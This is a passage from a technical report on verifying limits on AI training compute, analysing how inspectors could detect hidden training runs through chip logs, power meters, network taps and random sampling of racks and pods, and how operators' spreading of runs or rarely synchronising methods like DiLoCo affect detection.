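Both current studies used real hardware, but only one chip at a time. All of Kimpson's AI work used one small language model with 168 million parameters. Nobody has tested whether the method works on a supply shared by several chips, such as the feed of a rack running mixed jobs. The reference for such a rack would have to cover each job alone and the combinations of jobs the rack might run.

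### Finding the rhythm of training in a facility's power

A facility's power meter shows inspectors only the combined power use of all its chips. But the chips in a large training run usually all compute at the same time, then all exchange gradients. This cycle repeats about once a second, and power use falls by around 30% during each exchange. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because requests start and finish at different times.

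Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter could pick out this rhythm. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated the power readings. The training part of their model uses published figures, but they built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against measurements. In the main test, one large job accounts for 90% of the peak power and eight smaller training jobs share the rest. The detector has to determine whether the large job is training or inference.

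The rhythm drifts as hardware heats up or slows down, so the detector can't look for one fixed frequency. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. Then it finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

V = (L − J) / N

Here, L adds up how strongly the chosen frequencies stand out, J is the total size of the jumps between neighbouring frames, and N is the number of frames. A slowly drifting rhythm scores highly because the path can follow it with few jumps.

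When the operator did not try to hide training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Some disguises made training much harder to recognise in a single period, but over a day the detector still found at least 87% of runs that used the most effective ones. In a small experiment, the disguise that worked best over a day required 93% more computation to train an equally good model.

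Real runs may have a fainter rhythm than the simulated ones. In the simulation, chips spend 20–45% of each step exchanging data, while Konishi and colleagues measured only 16–19% at SAKURAONE. The detector also searches only for steps lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, though inspectors could use longer frames to search for slower ones.

Batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth out the rhythm in power draw, and an operator might install them for ordinary reasons, because large swings in power are a problem for the electricity grid. Inspectors would then have to place a meter between the batteries and the chips. Some inference jobs could set off a false alarm because they also process large batches at regular intervals.

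### Facilities and racks with mixed jobs

The example run would be harder to detect than the one in the main simulation because it uses only 10% of the chips. When Kimpson and colleagues reduced the large job's share to 20%, the detector still found every run, but they didn't test smaller shares.

A run is easier to pick out from unrelated work when its chips vary their power together, because their combined variation then grows in proportion to their number. For chips that vary independently, it grows only with the square root of their number. If each chip in the example facility varied by one unit, the 7,200 chips in the run would produce a combined variation of 7,200 units, while 64,800 independent chips would produce only about 255.

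In practice, the other chips would not all be independent, since the chips in any declared training run share that run's rhythm. If the agreement permits smaller runs, inspectors need to know which rhythm belongs to which run and how large each run is, and they can't learn either from the detector.

The same calculation suggests that a meter on a rack's power feed could still detect a run if some of the rack's chips were doing other work. If 64 of the 72 chips were in one run and the other eight worked independently, the run's power variation would be about 23 times as large as the combined variation of the other eight. If only eight chips were in the run and 64 worked independently, the two variations would be equal. Nobody has published a test of the detector on a rack feed.

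### Why total energy is not enough

A simpler meter would record only the total energy used, but operators could then hide a lot of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much energy NVIDIA A100 chips use for each operation. In one common number format, an operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. Inspectors therefore can't tell from total energy whether a chip did a few operations that used more energy each or a larger number that used less.

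In the worst case, declared work uses 42% of a chip's capacity. The energy used per declared operation is uncertain by 1.09 picojoules, which leaves enough energy for hidden work equal to 90% of capacity if each hidden operation uses 0.51 picojoules. Uncertainty about an idle chip's power use adds another 26%. Hidden work could therefore total 116% of capacity, which is possible because it could use a faster number format than the declared work.

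This is an upper limit, and the researchers built a schedule that would hide at least 41%. If inspectors could re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and the operator accepted further restrictions, the limit would fall to 5.9%. In the example facility, that is equivalent to about 4,250 chips, fewer than the 7,200 in the hidden run.

### Comparing the four kinds of reading

| Reading | What it covers | What it misses | Cost | Evidence so far |
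|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip log | One chip, including its past work | Work from which no record survives | About a week and a half of inspection for 29 chips, at Shavit's rate | Calculations only |
| Link between pods | A moment of traffic between two groups of chips | Runs that stay inside one pod | About $25,000 per 256 chips | Cost estimate, with no full-scale trial |
| Rack power feed | All 72 chips while the meter runs | Runs without a steady rhythm, and probably runs on few of the rack's chips | No published estimate | None for mixed racks |
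| Facility power meter | All chips while the meter runs | Runs without a steady rhythm, and possibly small ones | No published estimate, but few meters | Simulation |

A rack's power feed is the closest substitute for sampling chips, because inspectors can choose racks at random and one reading covers all 72 chips in a rack. If a rack meter always detected a run that used 64 chips per rack, inspectors could take 25 rack readings instead of reading all 1,800 chips in the 25 racks they would need to visit.

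A chip log would still be better for finding a run that had already ended, because an inspector who arrives a week later can read a snapshot from the chip but can't recover a signal that a meter or tap didn't record.

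## Does spreading a run over more racks or pods make it harder to find?

Spreading a run over more racks or pods doesn't hide it from inspectors who pick single chips at random from the whole facility. It can remove the advantage of sampling by pod, but inspectors who sample three racks in every pod still find the example run at least 95% of the time, wherever the operator puts it. Spreading helps the operator if inspectors exclude some chips from the sample or rely on a sensor that can't distinguish a few chips in a busy rack.

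The table compares four ways to place the same 7,200 chips, assuming that every chip holds evidence. In the last arrangement, the run uses 90 racks in every pod.

| Plan | Chips read | One full pod | 50 full racks in each of two pods | 10 full racks in each of ten pods | 8 chips in each of 900 racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random chips | 10 | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| One random chip in each pod | 10 | 100% | 75% | 65% | 65% |
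| 10 random racks, reading every chip | 720 | 65% | 65% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| One random rack in each pod, reading every chip | 720 | 100% | 75% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

### Why placement doesn't affect a random sample of chips

A simple random sample gives every set of ten chips the same chance of selection. The run escapes if the inspector happens to draw a set with none of its chips. If the facility has N chips, r of them took part in the run and the inspector reads n, the chance of this is

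(ways to choose n chips from N − r) / (ways to choose n chips from N)

*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) gives the same formula for nuclear inspections, where the items are containers and some hold less material than the operator declared. The formula depends on three counts, not on where the items are. If the operator moves the run to the same number of other chips, this changes which samples of ten miss it but not how many do.

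This remains true if the run spans several buildings or sites, as long as inspectors sample from all of them. Shavit notes that his scheme still works when an operator splits a run over several data centres, provided each uses the high-end chips that the scheme monitors.

Shavit also proves that using more chips for less time never lowers the detection probability.

### What spreading does to sampling by pod

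If inspectors read one chip in each of ten pods, the operator can keep detection from being certain by spreading the run over more than one pod. But spreading can't push the detection probability below that of ten independent random draws, because the chance of a miss is the product of the ten pods' miss probabilities, which is largest when they are all equal.

To see why, take any two pods with different shares of their chips in the run. Call the average of their miss probabilities m, so one is m + d and the other is m − d. They contribute (m + d)(m − d) = m² − d² to the product. If the operator moves chips from the fuller pod to the emptier one until they match, d becomes zero and the contribution rises to m².

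For example, if the run occupies half of each of two pods, the chance of missing it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If the operator moves half of one pod's share of the run to an empty pod, the chance rises to 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 28%. The operator can keep raising it this way until all ten pods have the same share, which gives the maximum of 0.9^10, or 35%.

Sampling by pod is never worse than sampling at random from the whole facility, with one small exception. A random sample from the whole facility doesn't pick the same item twice, which makes it very slightly better than independent draws. If a run uses ten full racks in every pod, sampling ten random racks finds it 65.3% of the time, compared with 65.1% for sampling one rack per pod. For single chips, the difference is about 0.002 percentage points.

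### Fewer chips in each rack

Spreading a run over more racks makes it easier to find if inspectors read every chip in the racks they sample, because they will detect the run in any rack where it used even one chip. A run on 7,200 chips needs at least 100 racks, so the operator can best avoid this kind of detection by filling racks completely. Inspectors then need to read 29 random racks for a 95% chance of finding the run. If the run uses half of each rack, it is spread over 200 racks and inspectors need to read only 14. If it uses eight chips per rack, it is spread over 900 racks and inspectors need to read only two.

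Whole racks are still not generally a good choice, because two racks hold 144 chips, while inspectors can find the run in any arrangement by reading 29 random chips. Whole racks are more useful when few chips hold evidence. If the record probability is 3%, inspectors need to read 33 whole racks to find a tightly packed run, but only about 15 if the operator has spread it over 900 racks.

### Thirty racks for any arrangement

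Inspectors can get a 95% chance of finding the run by reading one random chip in each of three racks per pod, or 30 chips in all. If the draws are independent, the chance that all 30 chips miss the run is at most 0.9^30, or 4.2%, and choosing three different racks in each pod can only lower it. Two racks per pod would not be enough, because the limit would then be 0.9^20, or 12%.

| Arrangement of the run | One chip in each of the 30 racks | Every chip in the 30 racks |
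|---|---|---|
| One full pod | 100% | 100% |
| 50 full racks in each of two pods | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 10 full racks in each of ten pods | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| 8 chips in each of 900 racks | 95.8% | Over 99.9% |

If 95% of the run's chips hold evidence, the lowest figure for one chip per rack falls to 95.0%, leaving no margin. The guarantee also covers only runs of at least 7,200 chips. For the same assurance about a run half that size, inspectors would need to sample six racks per pod.

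The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) solved a very similar problem decades ago. An operator who wants to take nuclear material might remove a little from several kinds of container, and the inspectors sample each kind separately. In its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, the IAEA (1982) sets the number of items to sample in each group at

n = N × (1 − β^(x/M))

where N is the number of items in the group, x is the amount of material in each item, M is the total amount that inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the chance of a miss that they accept. For a pod of 100 racks and a run that fills 100 racks, with β at 5%, the formula gives 2.95, which rounds up to three racks per pod.

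Under the IAEA's formula, dividing a theft between groups doesn't change the chance that inspectors miss it. If a thief takes half of M from one group and half from another, the inspectors miss each half with probability √0.05, or 22%. They miss both with probability √0.05 × √0.05, the same 5% as if the thief had taken all of M from one group. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, found a way to reduce the sample sizes for some measurements without losing this property.

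The manual tests it on a uranium fuel plant with seven groups of items, from which someone takes 1,500 kg of uranium. Inspectors sample 994 of about 67,700 items. The manual divides the theft in three ways, over three to five groups, and the chance of missing the theft is 4.4%, 4.9% and 4.3%. The manual also treats the problem as a game, in which the thief chooses the division that is hardest to detect and the inspectors choose their samples knowing this. The best samples are almost the same as before, with 479 items instead of 470 in one group, 477 instead of 475 in another, and no change in the rest.

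The formula is an approximation, and the manual warns that it can greatly overstate the chance of a miss when the altered items make up a large part of a group. This is why inspectors are certain to find a run that fills a pod, even though they planned for only a 95% chance of finding it.

### Places that inspectors leave out

These guarantees assume that any chip can be sampled. If inspectors skip groups of chips that look too small for a large run, an operator could divide the run among those groups, though training would be somewhat slower.

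Suppose inspectors skip groups containing 14,400 of the example facility's chips and draw 29 chips at random from the other 57,600. They have a 98% chance of finding the run if none of it is in the skipped groups, an 85% chance if half of it is, and no chance if all of it is. Drawing the 29 chips from all 72,000 would give them a 95% chance in every case.

Within one facility, inspectors can close this gap by taking just six random readings in the skipped groups. If the whole run were in those groups, it would occupy half of their chips, so the six readings would find it 98% of the time. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) makes the general point that inspectors may choose some items more often than others, but shouldn't exclude any item that could be the one they're looking for.

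Leaving out small sites is a more serious problem across a whole country. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers may become able to train a dangerous model across many sites that are each small enough to escape monitoring. It suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored sites. If that isn't enough, governments could monitor smaller sites too, but keeping track of chips would then be harder and more intrusive. Shavit suggests that chips for education and small-scale research could be exempt if their network connections made large-scale training impossible, but leaves open how inspectors would check the connections afterwards.

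The operator might also have sites that inspectors don't know about. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, inspectors would very probably know about large sites, but violators might still have small secret ones. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from production onward instead of looking for data centres. They cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of power capacity, many of which could host part of a divided run. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of randomly sampled chips from manufacture to destruction. This would be harder for chips already sold, though they think inspectors could perhaps trace many of those.

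### Following a hit to neighbouring racks

Spreading a run across pods can make it look smaller than it is, even after inspectors find part of it. If they follow up a hit by reading one chip in each of the other racks in the same pod, they measure only the part of the run in that pod.

| Arrangement of the run | Size that a search of one pod suggests |
|---|---|
| One full pod | 7,200 chips |
| 50 full racks in each of two pods | 3,600 chips |
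| 10 full racks in each of ten pods | 720 chips |
| 8 chips in each of 900 racks | About 720 chips |

Inspectors can see signs of this in the original 30 racks, which produce three hits on average however the operator places the run. If the run fills one pod, all the hits come from that pod. If it is spread evenly, the hits usually come from different pods, and inspectors should then widen the search.

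To measure a run that spans several pods, inspectors have to take random readings across the whole facility, which is slower than searching one pod. Searching one pod first therefore makes sense only if all the hits came from that pod.

### Sensors that cover a whole rack

Spreading a run over more racks makes inspectors more likely to choose a rack that contains part of it. Reading a chip's log works equally well whatever the neighbouring chips are doing, but a power meter on a rack might not detect a run that uses only a few of the rack's chips, so spreading the run makes metering less reliable.

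Suppose a meter always detects the run in a full rack, and detects it with probability d when the run uses only eight of the rack's chips. Packed into full racks, the run occupies 100 racks, and a meter on a random rack finds it 10% of the time. If the operator spreads the run over 900 racks, the chance is 0.9 × d, so spreading helps the operator only if d is below one ninth, or about 11%. If d were 5%, inspectors reading 29 racks would find the run 74% of the time, and they would need 66 racks to reach 95%. If d were zero, no number of separate rack readings would find the run.

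Nuclear inspectors have the same problem when their instruments are imprecise. In the method that Bevill and colleagues describe, inspectors flag a container if it measures more than three standard deviations below its declared content. If a thief takes a little from many containers, inspectors are more likely to choose an altered one but less likely to recognise it. The rule that it doesn't matter how the theft is divided then no longer holds, so inspectors have to calculate the detection probability for many ways of dividing it and plan for the lowest.

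Bevill and colleagues compared 810,000 ways of dividing a theft among three groups of cylinders at a uranium enrichment plant, using invented but realistic figures. The hardest to detect took about a fifth of the target amount from depleted uranium and the rest from enriched uranium, and inspectors had only an 11.2% chance of finding it. Inspectors could likewise test how well a rack meter works when different numbers of the rack's chips are in a run, then use the worst case to decide how many racks to sample.

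They could also add together simultaneous readings from several meters. If the chips outside the run vary independently, eight of the run's chips in one rack produce only as much variation as the other 64 chips. But across 30 random racks, about 216 chips would be in the run and 1,944 would not, and the run's chips would produce about five times as much variation as the others.

Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the sensor readings with the declared work. If some chips in a rack are secretly doing something else, the declared work may run more slowly than it should, or the rack may use more power than that work needs. A few chip logs from the same racks would provide a separate check that doesn't depend on how many of the rack's chips took part.

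### Runs divided among several owners

Shavit warns that several owners could each contribute a small share of their chips to one run. He thinks this is most likely under an international agreement, where a government could force its companies to take part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar practice, in which a developer divides a run among cloud companies so that each part is too small to report. The paper calls this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting up payments to evade money-laundering rules.

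Suppose ten owners each have 72,000 chips, and the run still uses 7,200 chips in total. The run takes up 10% of one owner's chips if that owner hosts all of it, or 1% of each owner's chips if all ten share it equally.

| Audit | One owner runs it all | Ten owners share it equally |
|---|---|---|
| 29 chips from one owner who took part | 95.3% | 25.3% |
| 29 chips from each of the ten | 95.3% | 94.6% |
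| 30 chips from each of the ten | 95.8% | 95.1% |

Sharing the run therefore helps hide it a lot if inspectors audit only one owner they suspect, but hardly at all if they audit every owner. The same proof applies, with the ten owners in place of ten pods. If inspectors audited one of the ten at random, sharing would raise their chance of finding part of the run from 9.5% to 25%.

Shavit proposes treating all owners as one large operator and sampling from all their chips together. With a worldwide pool of ten million chips, he estimates that inspectors would need 2.43 million samples a year to catch runs the size of GPT-3, but only 6,020 to catch a projected run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would require 2,430 inspectors for the GPT-3-sized runs and about six for the larger one. He concludes that joint monitoring is probably practical only for the largest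 runs.

Inspectors also have to recognise that the parts belong to the same run, since each part alone might be below the compute threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests monitoring how much data a group of chips exchanges with outside addresses, but says this would probably be difficult unless cloud companies share information with one another.

Shavit's transcripts might connect the owners' parts of a run more directly. If the owners combine their gradients during training, the weights on each owner's chips depend on everyone's data. A transcript that covered only one owner's part could not reproduce those weights, so it should fail the check. The owner would then have to disclose the rest of the run or leave the snapshot unexplained.

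## What does spreading a run cost the operator?

The slowdown from spreading a run depends on which chips the operator separates. If each rack holds complete copies of the model, moving some racks to other pods slows training by about 1% on a quiet network. If the operator splits the groups of chips that exchange the most data, training slows by about a fifth. Spreading can also leave free chips in places where other jobs can't use them. With newer training methods that rarely synchronise, distance slows training much less, so a run can cross several sites.

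### One training step, placed three ways

The Llama 3 70B configuration splits the model into eight pipeline stages and each stage into four tensor slices, so one replica takes 32 chips. Two replicas fit on 64 of the chips in an NVL72 rack, and only the gradients then have to leave the rack.

In Raffi and colleagues' configuration, each replica processes about 131,000 tokens per step. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so each chip performs 1.7 × 10^15 operations per step, which takes about 1.7 seconds at 10^15 operations a second. At Reflection's link speeds, tensor traffic inside the rack adds at least 24 milliseconds, pipeline messages 5 milliseconds, and gradients between racks 88 milliseconds. If none of this communication overlaps with computing, a step takes about 1.85 seconds.

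Links between pods can be slower than links within a pod. In *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured this at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. As communication spread over more pods, bandwidth fell by up to 17% for group operations, such as averaging gradients, and by up to 70% for messages between two chips, such as those in a pipeline. The table applies these worst cases to the example.

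| Arrangement | Traffic that moves to slower links | Extra time per step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole replicas in each rack, racks in different pods | 4.4 GB of gradients | 18 ms | 1% |
| Neighbouring pipeline stages in different pods | 4.3 GB of pipeline messages | 282 ms | 15% |
| Tensor groups split between racks | 21.5 GB of tensor traffic | 406 ms | 22% |

The first two slowdowns could be smaller in practice, because chips can send some gradients and pipeline messages while they compute. The estimate also leaves out the time chips spend waiting for their turn in the pipeline, and including it would reduce all three percentages. Faster chips would increase them. If the chips were twice as fast but the links stayed the same, splitting the tensor groups would slow training by 41%.

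A slower run also needs more chip time, which makes it easier to find. To finish a month-long run on schedule despite a 22% slowdown, the operator would need about 8,800 chips instead of 7,200. A random sample of 29 chips would then find the run 97.7% of the time instead of 95.3%, if all of the run's chips hold evidence.

### Measured slowdowns

Published measurements agree with the estimate that splitting the busiest groups reduces performance by about a fifth. They also show that the performance lost to distance depends on how busy the network is.

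| Source | Model and chips | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion parameters, mixture of experts; chip count not given | Expert groups kept in one rack, against placement that ignored racks | 20% more throughput |
| He and colleagues | Mixture of experts; 208 chips | New scheduler, against ByteDance's earlier system | 5.7% faster |
| He and colleagues | Mixture of experts; more than 9,600 chips | Same | 10.6% faster |
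| Raffi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, emulated; 224 chips | Busy network: groups of four servers under one switch, against ordinary placement | Slowdown of 5% instead of 15% |
| Raffi and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B, emulated; about 1,000 chips | Busy network, with the job spread over more than ten groups of racks, against the same job without deliberate competing traffic | Average slowdown of up to 65% |

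*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained its model of that name. NVIDIA ran reinforcement learning on GB200 chips in NVL72 racks. The training software had no information about which trays shared a rack, so it could split an expert group between racks without any warning. NVIDIA's engineers made each tray report its NVLink domain and used this to keep every expert group in one rack. This raised throughput by 20%, which means that throughput had been a sixth lower when the software ignored the racks.

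An inspector can't conclude from a loss of that size that someone was hiding a run. NVIDIA's engineers had split the groups by accident, and they gained another 10% by running each chip's software on the nearer of two processors. Operators also split expert groups deliberately when the model requires it. In a later phase of pretraining, which taught the model to handle very long texts, NVIDIA divided the experts among 128 chips, too many to fit in a 72-chip rack.

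The ByteDance results instead compare two schedulers that both placed the large job across several pods. The new one arranged it better. Every chip belongs to one pipeline group and one data-parallel group, and the scheduler can't keep both kinds of group together. In a test with 96 chips in two pods, keeping pipeline groups together worked best, but made training only about 2% faster. He and colleagues found that the gain grew with the size of the model. Their largest run lasted more than a month, so even a 10.6% gain saved a lot of chip time.

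Where a job sits within a pod hardly affects its speed. When He and colleagues moved a 24-billion-parameter model between servers in the same pod, its speed changed by at most 0.3%. An operator therefore has little reason to choose neighbouring racks within a pod, so inspectors can't assume that a run will fill a continuous row.

On a quiet network, placement across a whole supercomputer may not matter much either. Raffi and colleagues tested several systems with up to 2,400 chips and found that placement had little or no effect on how well a single job scaled. Placement made a difference when other jobs used the network at the same time. The worst result for a large job was on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, where the scheduler had spread a mixture-of-experts job over more than ten groups of racks. Mixture-of-experts jobs that stayed within three groups did not slow down noticeably.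 On LUMI, a Finnish system with eight chips per server, jobs that combined several kinds of parallelism showed no significant slowdown.

These tests sent real messages but replaced the computation with timed pauses. On one LUMI server, ordinary training software took about 2.5 times as long as the emulated version of the same job. Real jobs may therefore spend a smaller share of their time communicating, and be slowed less by a busy network, than these figures suggest.

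### How finely operators can divide a job

NVIDIA recommends how many of a job's trays Slurm should keep together in one NVL72 rack (the segment size). The last column of the table, calculated for the example facility, shows how far a 7,200-chip run could spread at each segment size.

| Job size | Recommended segment | Typical job | Most racks for a 7,200-chip run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 trays (512 chips) | 16 trays (64 chips) | Mixture-of-experts training | 113 |
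| 32–64 trays (128–256 chips) | 4 trays (16 chips) | Training a large dense model | 450 |
| Under 32 trays | 1 tray (4 chips) | Training a smaller model | 1,000 |

A dense model uses all of its weights for every token, so it has no experts to keep together. In the Llama example, the four chips that share tensor traffic fit in a single tray. Four-tray segments would keep that traffic inside the rack and send only pipeline messages and gradients between racks. Within one pod, each step would take about 4% longer than if each rack held whole replicas. The large penalty applies only when the operator splits a tensor or expert group across racks, and in many dense models the tensor groups are much smaller than a rack.

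NVIDIA offers the sizes as general guidance and advises users to test them on their own jobs. It also recommends 16-tray segments for any job of at least 32 trays that benefits from them. None of this guidance is specific to runs on thousands of chips, so the 450-rack figure is only what the segment size would allow. Inspectors can still expect a large mixture-of-experts run to fill most of each rack it uses, but they should be less confident about a dense model's run.

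### Free chips that other jobs can't use

Spreading a run also affects the facility's other users, because it can leave free chips scattered across servers, which engineers call fragmentation. A large job may need whole servers or racks, or groups of chips on the same server. If three servers have 3, 5 and 2 free chips, a job that needs two groups of four can't start even though ten chips are free, because only one server has room for a group.

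In *COMPASS-ABS*, Zhou and Wu (2026) measure the share of servers that are partly filled because of the scheduler. They count the partly filled servers, subtract the smallest number the same jobs could have left, and divide by the total number of servers. Their own scheduler keeps this share low by moving running jobs, which took about eight seconds per move on their test system.

Zhou and Wu replayed 90 minutes of a production record from a facility with eight-chip servers. Five of the six existing schedulers they tested left 60–80 servers partly filled when better placement could have freed or filled them. Those five left only 20–30 servers empty, and over 90% of the blocked jobs needed more than 30. These large jobs waited while 10–20% of the chips were idle. With their own scheduler, jobs were blocked for only about ten minutes in total.

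The same thing could happen with racks in the example facility. If the hidden run fills 100 racks, the other 900 each have room for a 64-chip segment of another job. If it instead uses 16 chips in each of 450 racks, each of those racks has only 56 chips left, so jobs that need 64-chip segments could use only the other 550 racks. The 25,200 free chips in the shared racks, over a third of the facility, would be available only to jobs with smaller segments. A facility whose other users mostly run small jobs might lose very little.

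Customers who need large blocks of chips would notice the longer wait. An inspector who found large jobs queuing while thousands of chips stood idle would have reason to ask why, but an ordinary scheduler can also cause this.

Operators can usually pack jobs tightly and still keep their chips busy. NVIDIA simulated a week of 15,000 jobs on 20,000 chips. Jobs of at least 32 trays used 16-tray segments, and smaller jobs used two-tray segments. Chip utilization was within about one percentage point of what it would have been if the scheduler had ignored the racks. The scheduler put most small jobs on the last two trays of each rack, which left the other 16 free for large jobs.

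### Training methods that synchronise rarely

In ordinary data parallelism, replicas average their gradients at every step. DiLoCo, a method that researchers published in 2024, does this much less often. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which has its own copy of the model and trains on its own data for H steps. The software then compares each learner's weights with the weights they all started from and averages the differences:

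Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all learners of (θ_start − θ_m)

Here M is the number of learners, θ_start is the shared starting weights and θ_m is the weights that learner m has reached. The software treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights, from which all the learners then continue. The update includes momentum, so it carries over part of the previous updates. Updating with momentum produced much better models than simply averaging the weights.

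DiLoCo's learners exchange updates only once every H steps, which divides total communication by H. But each exchange still sends the whole model at once, so the links must be just as fast to avoid making the learners wait. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different steps while training continues. This also lowers the peak bandwidth, but the learners still have to keep pace with one another.

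*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, removes that requirement. A central program collects each fragment from whichever learners are ready, as long as there are enough, and gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. If one learner fails, the others carry on. The Google team simulated chips that each failed about once a year. With 150,000 chips, conventional training that could drop failed chips spent 88% of its chip time on useful work, while 16 separate learners spent 99%. With 2.4 million chips, the figures were 40% and 86%.

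The team reports that the resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. Its training experiments used roughly a thousand chips, so the results for larger systems depend on the simulated failures. But reliability is a legitimate reason for operators to divide a run into loosely connected parts, and inspectors may eventually see many declared runs arranged this way.

### The largest runs over the internet

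*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run so far in which volunteers pooled their chips over ordinary internet connections. Each participant was expected to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, enough to hold a full copy of the 72-billion-parameter model. Participants could join and leave during the run.

The participants exchanged compressed updates every 30 steps. From every 4,096 weight changes, the software sent the 64 largest and kept the rest to add to later rounds. Each change sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so each group of 4,096 took 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 it would take as 32-bit numbers. Since participants sent updates only every 30 steps, they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent full 32-bit gradients at every step.

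By these figures, each participant uploaded about 2 GB per round, after roughly ten minutes of computing at 10^15 operations per second per chip. It also downloaded an update of the same size from every other participant selected for that round.

The table compares this run with two earlier internet runs and two models trained in single facilities. The compute column is calculated at six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

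| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, up to 112 chips | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, at least 8 chips per participant | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | One facility | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
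| Llama 2 70B | One facility | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did slightly better than the two conventionally trained models on this test and slightly worse on some others. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6%, compared with 82.9% for K2 and 84.3% for Llama 2. Lidin and colleagues think that differences in training data and methods explain most of these gaps. The models differ in too many ways to show how much quality, if any, the run lost by synchronising rarely. The team also had to extend the training schedule because fewer volunteers took part than expected.

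These runs are still far smaller than those of the leading companies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, written before Covenant-72B, estimates that the largest internet runs used 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, a leading model that xAI released in 2025. Covenant-72B used about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, the largest of those earlier runs, so Grok 4 used around 600 times as much as Covenant-72B. At 10^15 operations a second each, the 7,200 chips in the example run could do all of Covenant-72B's computing in about 18 hours.

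Large companies can connect their own sites with much faster links, so they don't need such heavy compression. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reports that several frontier models, including Google's Gemini, have already been trained on chips in more than one data centre. Electricity supply is another reason for companies to use several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that they could build smaller data centres near power plants with a few hundred megawatts to spare and train one model across all of them. For now, a very large run across several sites is therefore more likely to come from one big company than from volunteers.

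### Sampling several sites together

If a run can cross sites, inspectors have to treat the sites as one facility when they draw their sample. If the operator divides the run evenly between ten facilities like the example, inspectors need about 30 random chips from each, by the same arithmetic as for a run shared among ten owners. They also have to visit every site while its chips still hold evidence from the same period.

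Inspectors who find one part of the run can't tell from it how large the whole run is, and the training transcript may not show it. In a conventional run, a transcript that leaves out the other sites should fail the check, but with DiLoCo, a learner uses only its own data between exchanges. If the learners exchange updates every 30 steps, as in Covenant-72B, and inspectors re-run ten consecutive steps, they have a one-in-three chance of including an exchange. To be certain, they would need to re-run 30 consecutive steps.

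Rare synchronisation also makes network taps much less useful. If a run that had produced a tenth of the traffic between pods sent 4,400 times less data, and other traffic stayed the same, inspectors would need to check nearly 120,000 random captures instead of 29. Power meters could also become less reliable for finding large runs, because learners that work at their own pace don't raise and lower their power use together. Rare synchronisation doesn't weaken a random sample of chip logs, because every chip still holds part of the model and can record a snapshot of it.

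## How can inspectors trust the network map?

Inspectors can see how a facility is cabled today, but they depend largely on the operator's records for how its chips were connected during an earlier training run. Some proposals avoid the problem by fixing the connections in advance, so that chips sit in small groups that can't exchange data with each other fast enough to train a large model together. If the map may be wrong, a sample organised by pod may lose its advantage over a random sample, but it does no worse as long as the map lists every chip.

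Shavit excluded methods for confirming past connections from the scope of his 2023 paper, and there still appears to be no complete method. Inspectors would have to combine several kinds of evidence, most of which researchers proposed for other purposes.

A network map can show which racks share switches (the wiring) or which racks worked on the same job (the allocation). Inspectors need the wiring map to sample by pod. After a hit, they can use the allocation map to see how far the job extended.

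| Evidence | What it can show | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Cabling inspection | Which racks are connected on the day of the visit | Inspectors |
| Cameras | Whether anyone has moved cables or racks between visits | Inspectors, if they seal the cameras |
| Switch configurations | Which connected racks can exchange data, and how fast | Operator |
| Scheduler allocation logs | Which trays each job used, and when | Operator or cloud provider |
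| Compute accounting | Whether the declared jobs explain all the work done | Inspectors run the sensors, but the operator declares the jobs |

### Cables and cameras

To check the wiring, inspectors could pick racks at random, follow their cables to the switches and compare what they find with the operator's map. If 59 random racks all match, inspectors can be 95% confident that the map is right for at least 95% of racks. The same calculation gives a sample of 59 chips for detecting a run on 5% of a facility. In halls with optical circuit switches, though, the cables show only which racks the operator could have connected.

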